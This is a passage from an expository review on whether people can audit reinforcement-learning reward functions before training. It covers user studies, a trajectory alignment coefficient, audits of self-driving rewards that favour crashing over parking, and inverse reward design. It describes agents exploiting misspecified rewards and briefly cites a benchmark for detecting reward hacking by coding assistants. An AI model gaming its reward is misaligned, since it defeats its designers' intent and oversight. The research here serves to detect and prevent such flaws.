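Participant P23 submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. Booth and colleagues found it valid when the food and water are on adjacent corners but not when they are as far apart as possible. In the second case, the optimal policy keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty because this gives the highest average reward per step.

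An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step if constant drinking prevents thirst completely. If it is instead thirsty on the 10% of steps when thirst occurs, it earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.445 per step.

The alternative is to commute. Suppose the food is k steps from the water. The agent sets out after drinking and has 10 steps on average until it becomes thirsty. The average number of those steps that it spends walking outward is

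L = (1 − 0.9ᵏ) / 0.1

This is less than k because thirst sometimes strikes on the way and the agent turns back. It spends the remaining 10 − L steps eating, then needs L steps to walk back while thirsty. One cycle therefore takes 10 + L steps on average and earns 0.5L + (10 − L) − 0.05L. Dividing the total reward by the length of the cycle gives

average reward per step = (10 − 0.55L) / (10 + L)

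| Steps from water to food | L | Reward per step, commuting | Reward per step, staying at the water | Steps without hunger, commuting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 57% |
| 6 | 4.69 | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 36% |
| 9 | 6.13 | 0.41 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 24% |

Commuting earns more than staying at the water when the distance is 3 steps, the shortest in the 4×4 grid, but less when it is 9 steps, the longest. Staying achieves nothing on the task metric at any distance.

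This simplified calculation assumes that the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty. It leaves out discounting, the 200-step limit, the step spent drinking, and the single step on which the agent has just eaten and just become thirsty. Including the last two would change the commuting figures by at most about 0.05 and would not change which option is best at 3 or 9 steps.

The same algebra gives a limit for the second number, the reward for being only hungry. If the first and last numbers stay at −0.05 and 1, and constant drinking prevents thirst, commuting is better when the second number is below 1 − 0.105L. That limit is about 0.72 when the food is 3 steps away and 0.36 when it is 9 steps away. In the 6×6 grid, where the distance can be 16 steps, it is about 0.14. P23's value of 0.5 therefore works at 3 steps but not at 9, and the reward does not include the distance. A potential-based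 bonus for not being thirsty would have avoided the problem at every distance.

P23 was among the minority who considered accumulation. At one point they said that a positive reward for being only hungry was a bad idea because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", and that penalising hunger and thirst together made this worse. The reward they submitted has both features, so knowing the principle evidently didn't stop them from violating it. To find out whether 0.5 was too much, they would have needed the limit above or a run of value iteration on the hardest layout.

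### Rewards tuned to a training run

Any of the available algorithms could learn from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of participants shaped their rewards, and they tried 4.1 different rewards on average. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

Trial and error can fit a reward to one algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues tested for this among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of three learning algorithms. They counted a final reward as overfitted if one of the same person's earlier attempts beat it by a set margin with at least one algorithm. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had overfitted by this definition. The margin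 amounts to only 4 steps without hunger per 200-step episode, so some of the 15 may have lost little.

With an algorithm called DDQN, participant P20's earlier reward of [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode, but their final reward of [−5, 15, 5, 100] gave about 0.2. Divided by 100, the final reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which by the limit above favours commuting at both 3 and 9 steps. Its optimal policy therefore appears to be right, but the agent did not learn it. The larger scale is a likely cause, since multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change the optimal policy but can disrupt a neural network's training.

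Booth and colleagues also ran larger experiments without participants. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the game and ranked the rewards by the agents' task performance, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Under the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged between 2 and 10 steps without hunger per episode at γ = 0.99, and between 43 and 51 at γ = 0.8.

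Some of those differences could arise because the discount factor changes the optimal policy. But rankings also varied between learning algorithms in a test of 107 participant-written rewards that were valid in the easy layouts. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. So even a reader who correctly works out the optimal policy has little basis for predicting how well a particular algorithm will learn it.

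Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. This would also help an auditor. In their game, the first definition would be [0, 0, 1, 1], which anyone can check against the instructions, and it would stay the same while people adjusted the second to improve training. The auditor would still have to check whether the second reward leads to the same behaviour as the first.

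### Recognising behaviour is easier than finding it

People did much better in an experiment in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025). The experiment compared rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end of a task, such as a suitcase being in a certain place. Most participants had never taken an AI course.

The experiment used three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to charge its battery and carry a passenger. Each task had six or seven true-or-false facts and four or five actions, one of which ended the task. A reward was a table of scores for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true. One example gave 50 points for ending the task while the robot was holding the suitcase.

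Fifteen people saw a reward for each task and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right in 41 of 45 cases (91%), compared with 42 of 45 (93%) when they saw goals instead. Guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. Most still said goals were easier to work with.

Another 15 people watched a video and wrote a reward that would produce the behaviour in it. Of the 45 rewards, 24 (53%) were wrong. People also wrote goals, and 37 of 45 (82%) were wrong, mostly because they listed facts that had been true only partway through the video. For example, they might write that the robot was holding the suitcase, although it had put it down by the end. When Rani and colleagues repeated the experiment with five new people and animations that showed facts becoming false, the error rates fell to 33% for rewards and 27% for goals.

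The 91% is compatible with the practitioners' failures in Hungry Thirsty because the two experiments asked people to do different things. Someone choosing among three videos can add up the scores for each one and pick the highest total, but someone checking a reward before training has no videos and has to think of the behaviour that scores highest among everything the agent could do. P25's difficulty was in thinking of an agent that drinks for 200 steps, and P25 would probably have had little trouble if one of three videos had shown it.

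The tasks also ruled out the kind of mistake the practitioners made. Rani and colleagues point out that their agents could not get stuck in loops and that nothing in the environment was random. Participants therefore could not accidentally write a reward that made it worthwhile to repeat a useful step forever, and they did not have to weigh a long walk against the chance of thirst. There were also few enough facts for participants to consider them all. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be possible in larger tasks, and they call their findings preliminary.

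The result is still encouraging for audits in which a colleague or a search program supplies the candidate behaviours, because even novices may be able to say which of them a simple reward favours. The colleague or program then has to come up with the bad behaviour.

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. They knew that the agent scored 4 for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. After each round of corrections, most of them saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse.

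Participants were significantly better at spotting bad updates when the two policies played on a grid chosen to make their scores differ as much as possible. For P23's reward, that method would give a layout with the food and water far apart. But choosing the layout requires a trusted score, so the method suits a designer who already has a task metric as code.

### Checking a reward against ranked behaviour

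A designer without a task metric may still be able to say which of two behaviours is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score for a reward, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, and a program ranks the same trajectories by their return under the proposed reward and discount factor. The coefficient is

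σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete reversal.

In the paper's example, a car earns a return of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4. The reward ranks this option above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

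The coefficient can reveal the trap in the block program from the first section. Suppose the gripper has the block just under the 20 cm line, and a person ranks lifting it to 20 cm first, holding it at 19 cm second, and dropping it and moving 30 cm away last. If γ = 0.95 and success ends the episode, the returns are 2.25, 44 and about 1.9, in that order. Holding the block earns more than lifting it, so one of the three pairs is in the wrong order and σ = 0.33. If the episode continues after success, the returns are 45, 44 and about 1.9, and σ = 1. The coefficient changes because it is based on the returns of complete trajectories, which reflect the rule for ending episodes.

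Muslimani and colleagues prove that adding a potential-based shaping term does not change the coefficient in an endless task if the trajectories in each comparison start the same way. The designer can use the coefficient without training an agent on the reward being checked and, unlike with EPIC, without a correct reward to compare against.

The result depends on which trajectories the person ranks. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a sample from one part of the environment may not reveal problems elsewhere, and they recommend including clearly different behaviours. In Hungry Thirsty, they calculated the coefficient for 54 rewards using 12 trajectories and again using 1,200, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.83. That is good agreement for so few trajectories, but the game is small. If someone ranking behaviours for the block program omitted holding the block at 19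 cm, the remaining pair would be in the right order and σ would be 1, even when success ends the episode.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people by asking 11 practitioners to choose between rewards for the 4×4 version of Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners first saw 12 trajectories, ranked by a supposed expert, with video clips. They then picked the better of two rewards four times in each of three conditions. In the first, they saw only the rewards. In the second, they also saw each reward's coefficient. The third added a plot of how the expert's ranking differed from the reward's. The better reward in each pair was the one that produced better agents, averaged over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

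| Condition | Average share of correct choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

When participants saw only the rewards, 55% did no better than guessing, although three made no mistakes. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six participants spent more time in this condition than with the coefficient and still made worse choices.

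The paper's list of reward pairs suggests that the task should have been easier than this. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger per episode, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better reward. In all 11, the worse reward gives a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, while the better one gives zero or less. Someone who applied P23's principle to every pair would have got 11 right without calculating anything. The practitioners had the information they needed, but many didn't know which part of the reward to check.

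This rule is useful for the game but isn't a general test. The reward [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] is the worse option in 4 of the 12 pairs. Its second number is below the limit of 0.36 for the longest distance, so commuting should be its optimal policy in every layout of the small grid, but agents trained on it averaged only 1.6 steps without hunger. In those pairs, a participant who correctly calculated the optimal policies could have found nothing wrong with either reward. The study therefore measures how well people can pick a reward that trains good agents, which depends only partly on detecting misspecification.

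The coefficient may look better in this study than it would in practice. The supposed expert's ranking came from the task metric and contained no errors, so participants could choose well simply by picking the reward with the higher coefficient. A real expert can be inconsistent or overlook something. The measured times also exclude the work of producing the ranking. The sample was small, with 11 participants and only 44 choices in each condition.

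### What happens as rewards get longer

A reward with dozens of terms is harder to keep in mind than one with four numbers. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned experiments on how to explain more complicated rewards. They considered rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the distance to a target.

One way to explain a reward function is to show people all its features and their weights, which is the closest to handing them the code. Other approaches show only some of the features, or combine related features into fewer, broader ones called abstractions. A third kind explains the reward through behaviour, by showing the best and worst trajectories or what the agent does in important states.

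Sanneman and Shah proposed testing two kinds of understanding of a reward function. For the first, people say which features matter and how much. For the second, they pick the best of several trajectories or produce one themselves. This is close to the difference between knowing what a program computes and knowing which behaviour maximises its output. Sanneman and Shah warned that people might understand every weight and still be unable to work out the best plan.

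*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reported that as the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and found the work more demanding. Showing the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, which supports the basic case for readable rewards. But giving people all or nearly all of the information also increased their workload. Abstractions were the next most effective approach, and they reduced the workload for complex rewards.

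Programmers create an abstraction whenever they put several lines of code into a named function. A function named `grasped`, for example, saves a reader from thinking about contact forces and angles. But an auditor who relies on the name has to trust that the function matches it, which leaves the code inside the function unchecked.

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) studied this tradeoff using automatically generated abstractions. They measured an abstraction's complexity by how much information it keeps about the original features, and its distortion by how badly it predicts the reward. People then used abstractions of varying quality in two tasks, moving around a grid and collecting coloured samples. More complex abstractions led to higher workload in both tasks.

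One of their tests asked people to rank the features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that the person's ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons in the two rankings combined. For example, the grasp-and-lift reward in *FOCUS* gives weights of 15 to lifting, 10 to reaching and 8 to grasping. A reader who swaps reaching and grasping gets two of the three comparisons right. The two rankings contain four distinct comparisons, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

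In both tasks, people ranked the features more accurately when the abstraction had less distortion. In a second test, people had to demonstrate the best behaviour, and the relationship was significant only in the grid task. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the more complicated graphics in the colour task may explain the difference. Since a more accurate explanation did not reliably help people work out what the agent should do, testing auditors only on what the terms of a reward program are and which has the largest weight could overstate their understanding.

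Breaking a reward into parts can also help people understand an agent that is already trained. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 non-experts: a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that the agent responds to, and a bar chart of how much future reward of each type the agent expected from an action. Only the two together gave people a significantly better understanding of the agent than no explanation. The bars show accumulated reward, which most practitioners in Hungry Thirsty neglected, but they come from a trained agent, so an audit before training cannot use them.

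### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how many planted flaws reviewers find in reward programs, whether written by people or by language models. Booth and colleagues studied people writing rewards, while Rani and colleagues and Muslimani and colleagues gave readers a few options to choose from. No participant in these experiments had to decide whether anything was wrong with a single unfamiliar program, as an audit before training requires.

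Studies of machine-written code have addressed related problems. Sun and colleagues measured how often language models write reward code that fails to run, typically because it uses undefined variables or doesn't follow the required template. A computer can find these errors by running the code, so we can't learn much from them about how useful a human reader would be. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), reviewers look for planted exploits in transcripts of a coding assistant at work. They can see what the agent did, which someone reading reward code would have to predict.

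An experiment to fill the gap could start with working reward programs for simulated tasks, some written by people and some by language models. The researchers would plant one flaw in half of them. Some flaws should be visible in the code alone, such as a wrong sign or a success test that doesn't check the grasp. Others should depend on facts outside the code, as in P23's reward or the block program when success ends the episode. For each program, including the supposedly sound ones, the researchers would need to calculate the optimal policy or train agents on the reward. Otherwise they could mistake a harmless oddity for a flaw, or overlook a real flaw they had not planted.

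Reviewers should have experience with reinforcement learning but should not have written the programs. One group would see only the code and a description of the task. A second would also get the discount factor and the rules of the environment, including when an episode ends. A third could run the program on trajectories of its choice. If the second group did much better than the first, the missing information would be the main obstacle. If only the third did well, the obstacle would be calculating the rewards.

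The reviewers would say whether each program was safe to train on and, if not, describe the behaviour that would exploit it. Some of the programs would have to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The descriptions would show which reviewers had found the planted flaw and which had objected to something harmless. Telling some reviewers that a language model wrote the code and others that a colleague did would also show whether the supposed author affects how carefully they read.

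The study would need to be larger than the existing ones. Detecting an improvement from 65% to 80% correct, with the usual thresholds for significance and power, takes about 140 independent judgements in each group. It takes more judgements if each reviewer assesses several programs, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

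## Audits of published reward functions for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for flaws in published reward functions from 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected venues for driving research. They studied ten of these closely, asking the papers' authors for missing details and presenting each reward in a standard format. Their study, which also appeared in a journal in 2023, still appears to be the fullest audit of hand-written rewards. Nobody seems to have tested reviewers by planting flaws in reward programs and counting how many flaws they find.

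Most of the ten rewards are sums of three to five terms and would take only a few lines of code, so their length does not make them hard to audit.

### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues audited the rewards with eight checks, which differ in how much an auditor needs besides the reward itself.

| Check | What the auditor looks for | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that pay for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | The reward's text |
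| Preference order | Two trajectories that the reward ranks against human consensus | Computed returns |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which the reward stops favouring driving over staying parked | Computed returns and an acceptable crash rate |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns a trained agent more reward | A trained agent |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward ignores | The reward's text and a list of outcomes |
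| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | The reward's text |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward that the designer tuned until the agent behaved well | The design history |
| Incomplete specification | No stated discount factor, termination rule or length of time step | The published description |

A reward that fails any of the top four checks is flawed, while failing any of the other four is only a warning. An auditor can do seven of the eight checks before any agent trains on the reward.

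The check for shaping needs the least work. Thirteen of the 19 reward functions contained shaping terms, and two more arguably did. Some rewarded overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles. Others penalised changing lanes, straying from the centre of the lane or, in one case, having the turn signal on. These rules of thumb for good driving can fail. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

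Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 papers, eight of which were among the ten they studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping would. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, on a racing game, reported that its cars missed the fastest line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

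Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement when a paper never states its true objective. For example, one reward encouraged the car to keep right when the lane was free, which is a legal requirement in some US states but only a habit in others.

An auditor looking for missing attributes needs a list to compare with the reward. Knox and colleagues suggest progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. A reward that includes progress but omits passengers' experience does not penalise hard braking. Redundancy is easier to overlook because each term looks sensible by itself. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice.

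Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, termination rules and time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors, who did not always know. One first author, whose paper was on highway driving, could not say how much simulated time passed in each step. Another, whose paper was on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, only suspected that the discount factor was 0.99. Such details can determine which behaviour earns the most reward, as in the block program, so no one could have completed this audit from the published papers alone.

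Eight papers also describe how the reward was designed. In all eight, the designers had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove well enough, the same habit that Booth and colleagues found in their survey. This may be why Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes, such as a car driving in circles to collect points. A designer who watches the agent will notice circling and fix the reward, but is much less likely to learn how the reward ranks behaviours that the agent never tries.

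### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues checked the preference order by comparing two trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They assumed that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car, then calculated each trajectory's return under each reward function. They could do this for only nine of the ten papers, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the other one.

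Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than the alternative. The returns in this table come from the appendix to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The third column shows how long a car must drive normally to accumulate enough reward to offset the collision penalty.

| Task and year | Collision penalty | Time to earn it back | Return, crash halfway | Return, parked |
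|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA paper, 2017 | 0.00002 | About a millionth of a second | 501 | 0 |
| City driving, 2018 | 100 | 0.17 s | 16,900 | 0 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 0.2 s | 601.5 | −50 |
| Highway, 2019 | 10 | 0.33 s | About 670 | 0 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 50 | 6.7 s | 174.8 | −3,711 |
| City driving from camera images, 2020 | 1 | 0.1 s | 599 | 25 |
| Racing game, 2018 | None | – | 532,980 | 0 |

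The racing game arguably doesn't belong in this comparison, since a crash there hurts nobody, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without it, the count is six of eight.

Several of these rewards have flaws that are easy to miss at first. In the roundabout task, the car loses 10 points for a collision but earns up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second, so it can make up the loss in two tenths of a second. The collision penalty can still seem large because the penalty for leaving the lane is only 1 point. Judging each number by itself was also the most common mistake in Hungry Thirsty.

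The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts collision damage multiplied by 0.00002. Damage runs from 0 to 1, so the penalty for wrecking the car cancels out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. A reader would probably notice such a small weight, but would need to know the range of the damage variable to be sure it was too small, because the same weight could be sensible if damage ran into the millions.

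All nine rewards rank a successful trip above a crash, so crashing is not the best policy even under those that rank it above parking. For the seven in the table, the successful trip ranks higher mainly because a crash forfeits the points the rest of the journey would have earned. Under the CARLA reward, crashing halfway through a 1 km trip forfeits about 500 points of progress, which is 25 million times the penalty for the damage itself. The main deterrent to crashing is therefore the rule that a collision ends the episode, and that rule is not in the reward formula.

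Discounting weakens this deterrent. Knox and colleagues added up rewards without a discount, as is usual for tasks with a definite end, but nearly all the papers used one in training. At ten steps per second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, all of a car's future driving is worth about as much as ten seconds of undiscounted driving.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

Two reward functions gave the parked car a higher score than the crash. Knox and colleagues tested these two further by working out how often a car could crash before it would score higher by not driving at all.

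An invented reward makes the calculation easier to follow. Suppose a 10 km trip pays 1 point per km, a crash halfway costs c points, and staying parked pays 0. A successful trip has a return of 10, and a trip that ends in a crash has a return of 5 − c. If a share p of trips succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

10p + (1 − p)(5 − c) = 0

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

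p / (1 − p) = (c − 5) / 10

Between one crash and the next, the car covers 10 km on each successful trip and 5 km on the trip that ends badly. The distance per collision is therefore

10 × (c − 5) / 10 + 5 = c

If a reward function gives one point per kilometre and subtracts c points per crash, driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the car averages more than c kilometres per crash, whatever the trip length. With a penalty of 10, a car can crash every 10 km and still score as well as a parked one, though the penalty may look severe because it equals the reward for a whole successful 10 km trip. If c is below 5, even a car that crashes halfway through every such trip scores higher than a parked one, because it covers 5 km per crash.

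The auditor can compare the penalty with human crash rates. Knox and colleagues took police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied them by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. The strictest allowed a crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's rate. This implies that a drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash and a sober one about 75,000 km. In the invented reward, c would have to be about 2,000 to match the drunk teenager and about 75,000 to match the sober one.

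These comparisons are rough. Police reports leave out many minor collisions, and the strictest reward is for driving at walking pace through crowds on maps 40 metres wide, where each kilometre contains far more hazards than on an ordinary road. But better crash statistics are unlikely to close a gap of this size.

The other reward that passed the crash-against-parking comparison is for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, which gives a return of 0.8. A crash halfway has a return of −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit has a return of −1. Driving and waiting have the same expected return when p, the probability of crossing safely, is 0.83, so an agent maximizing this reward would choose to drive as long as its risk of crashing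 was below about one in six.

The same paper also used intersections with a blocked view, where the time limit was 60 seconds, so waiting loses 3 points. If nothing else changes, crossing can then score better than waiting even if more than one crossing in three ends in a crash. The formula is the same in both cases, but the longer time limit doubles the crash rate at which crossing and waiting score equally.

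The value of staying parked matters just as much for the strictest reward. It subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, or 120 points over the two minutes that Knox and colleagues allowed. A successful trip also has a negative return, about −31. If the car could decline a trip without the time penalty, parking would score higher than even a perfect drive.

The appendix includes enough working to check these figures, and one of them is wrong. It lists the return for a crash under the strictest reward as −515.71, which is what the formula produces if the car is stationary when it crashes. At the average speed that Knox and colleagues say they assumed, the return is about −2,342. Their indifference point of 1.02 km follows from this second value, so the error seems to be only in the printed return. Using −515.71 would give about 0.2 km and the same conclusion.

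Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly to stay parked, so that it never improves. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. An auditor would then check the final penalty, and the temporarily lower penalty would be an explicit part of the training schedule.

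Knox and colleagues also suggest measuring every outcome in money. This would make the weights easier to check, because people can dispute a dollar value without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1, the penalty for a crash that kills one person should equal the reward for 11.6 million km of travel.

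### What authors and reviewers had missed

This audit is good evidence that people can check a written reward before training. Knox and colleagues found serious flaws without training an agent, using arithmetic that fits on a page. They would have had much more trouble with a learned reward model, which has no collision penalty to look up.

These findings are also evidence against relying on readability. The formulas were short, and their authors and the peer reviewers of respected venues had already accepted them. Missing information does not explain the small collision penalties, because the authors knew the discount factors and termination rules or could have found them. It is more likely that nobody calculated the return of a parked car.

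The reviewers may not have been looking for this kind of flaw. They were judging research on learning algorithms, and most of the papers with reward shaping measured success by something other than return, such as how often the car reached its goal. None of the published rewards was about to be used in a car carrying passengers. The audit therefore shows that experts who were focused on other questions let several obvious flaws through, but not how many flaws a reviewer would miss when told to find them.

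The audit also does not show how much harm the flaws did. Knox and colleagues did not retrain the cars with larger penalties to see whether they crashed less. They point out that when a paper doesn't report return, readers can't tell whether frequent collisions come from a bad reward or from an agent that failed to optimise it.

### Finding the revealing trajectory

The comparison with a parked car is easy once someone has suggested it, but other comparisons take more imagination. For example, a reward for the share of the route completed gives the same average score to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and never starts the rest, even though it seems a fair measure of progress. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

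*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, found only one comprehensive framework for validating rewards. It argues that the framework's main weakness is its reliance on manual checks, because people cannot check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. It calls for automatic checks, perhaps starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios.

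An earlier proposal was to have the agent allow for whatever the designer forgot. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment for which the designer wrote it. Their main assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in that environment. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, they write this as

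P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ])

w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and w* is the set that would express the true intent. φ contains the feature totals, such as the number of grass squares crossed, for a trajectory the agent follows when it pursues w̃ in the training environment. E is the average over such trajectories, and β is how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, given w̃.

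In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has dirt and grass but no lava, and the designer doesn't think about lava. Since every weight on lava would produce the same behaviour on that map, the written reward provides no information about which weight the designer would want. The robot therefore treats a wide range of lava weights as possible.

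The robot then plans for the worst case among the plausible reward functions. Suppose the written reward subtracts 1 point for each dirt square and gives lava a weight of 0. The robot can take a shortcut across three dirt squares and one lava square, or a detour across eight dirt squares. Under the written reward, the shortcut scores higher, with −3 compared with −8 for the detour. But if the plausible weights on lava include −20, the shortcut's worst case is −23, so the robot takes the detour.

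In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, though it did less well when a classifier had first labelled each square as one of the familiar terrains. The researchers drew the rewards at random or set them by hand instead of having designers write them, so the experiments do not show whether real designers make the kind of error the method assumes.

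Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one. The method needs the true reward to be close to some weighted sum of the available features, and it requires solving many planning problems. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to using the method well.

This suggests that auditors could look for weights that the training environment never tested. For example, if a careful car can always avoid a crash in the simulator, collision penalties of 10 and 75,000 might produce the same driving, so good behaviour there would be no evidence that 10 is right. The auditor would know to ask about the collision penalty without having to think of a parked car.

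*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that helps a designer choose which environments to test. The designer writes a reward that works in a few environments, and the program estimates which other rewards the designer might have meant. It then picks, from a sample of new environments, the one expected to narrow down the possibilities most. The designer watches what the car would do there under the current reward and revises the reward if necessary. The process then repeats.

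The researchers tested this search on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other vehicles and obstacles. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, whose true reward the researchers knew, the search led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles.

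Fourteen robotics experts then tried the three methods. Rewards designed with the search produced the fewest violations of seven rules covering things like collisions and leaving the road. The search also found near misses that the experts rated as bad driving even though they broke none of the rules, so a fixed list of forbidden outcomes would not have caught them.

People recognise bad behaviour more easily than they think of it, so in He and Dragan's method a program does the search and the designer judges the results. The car in their experiment planned its route from known dynamics, so the designer could see the results without training an agent. The search would be far too slow if each candidate behaviour required a full training run, a problem they leave open.

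Their method also requires a large collection of possible environments. It can't find situations outside that collection, and they don't guarantee that it will find the dangerous ones within it. All 14 experts came from the researchers' institution, and the reward had only six features.

Writing a single reward for many environments is difficult. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the same kind of inference combines them into one. Each separate reward is easier to get right, but the combined reward is an estimate that nobody wrote, so an auditor would have to check it too.

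### Later audits in robotics and medicine

No later audit of written rewards in driving, medicine or robotics appears to be as large as this one. Researchers have recently instead either developed tools for individual checks or published rewards in enough detail for others to audit.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a version of the preference check with 11 practitioners. Participants set the weights on eight reward features for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They saw video clips of 15 pairs of trajectories, with an expert's preference for each pair. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return of every trajectory and could check whether the reward agreed with the expert. Six participants also saw the alignment coefficient from the previous section.

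Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% when the designer had not. The five designers without it had all the returns they needed to check each pair, so having the right calculations wasn't enough for most of them. Their average success rate of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20, is possible only if one designer's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four almost never did. With groups this small, one or two people could change the result a lot. Even the designers with the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

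In medicine, *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) prints a reward function, with all its weights, for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The function gives 15 points if the simulated patient survives, −15 if the patient dies and −10 for violating treatment guidelines. Smaller terms track organ failure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. The function then divides the total by 10 and limits the result to between −2 and 2.

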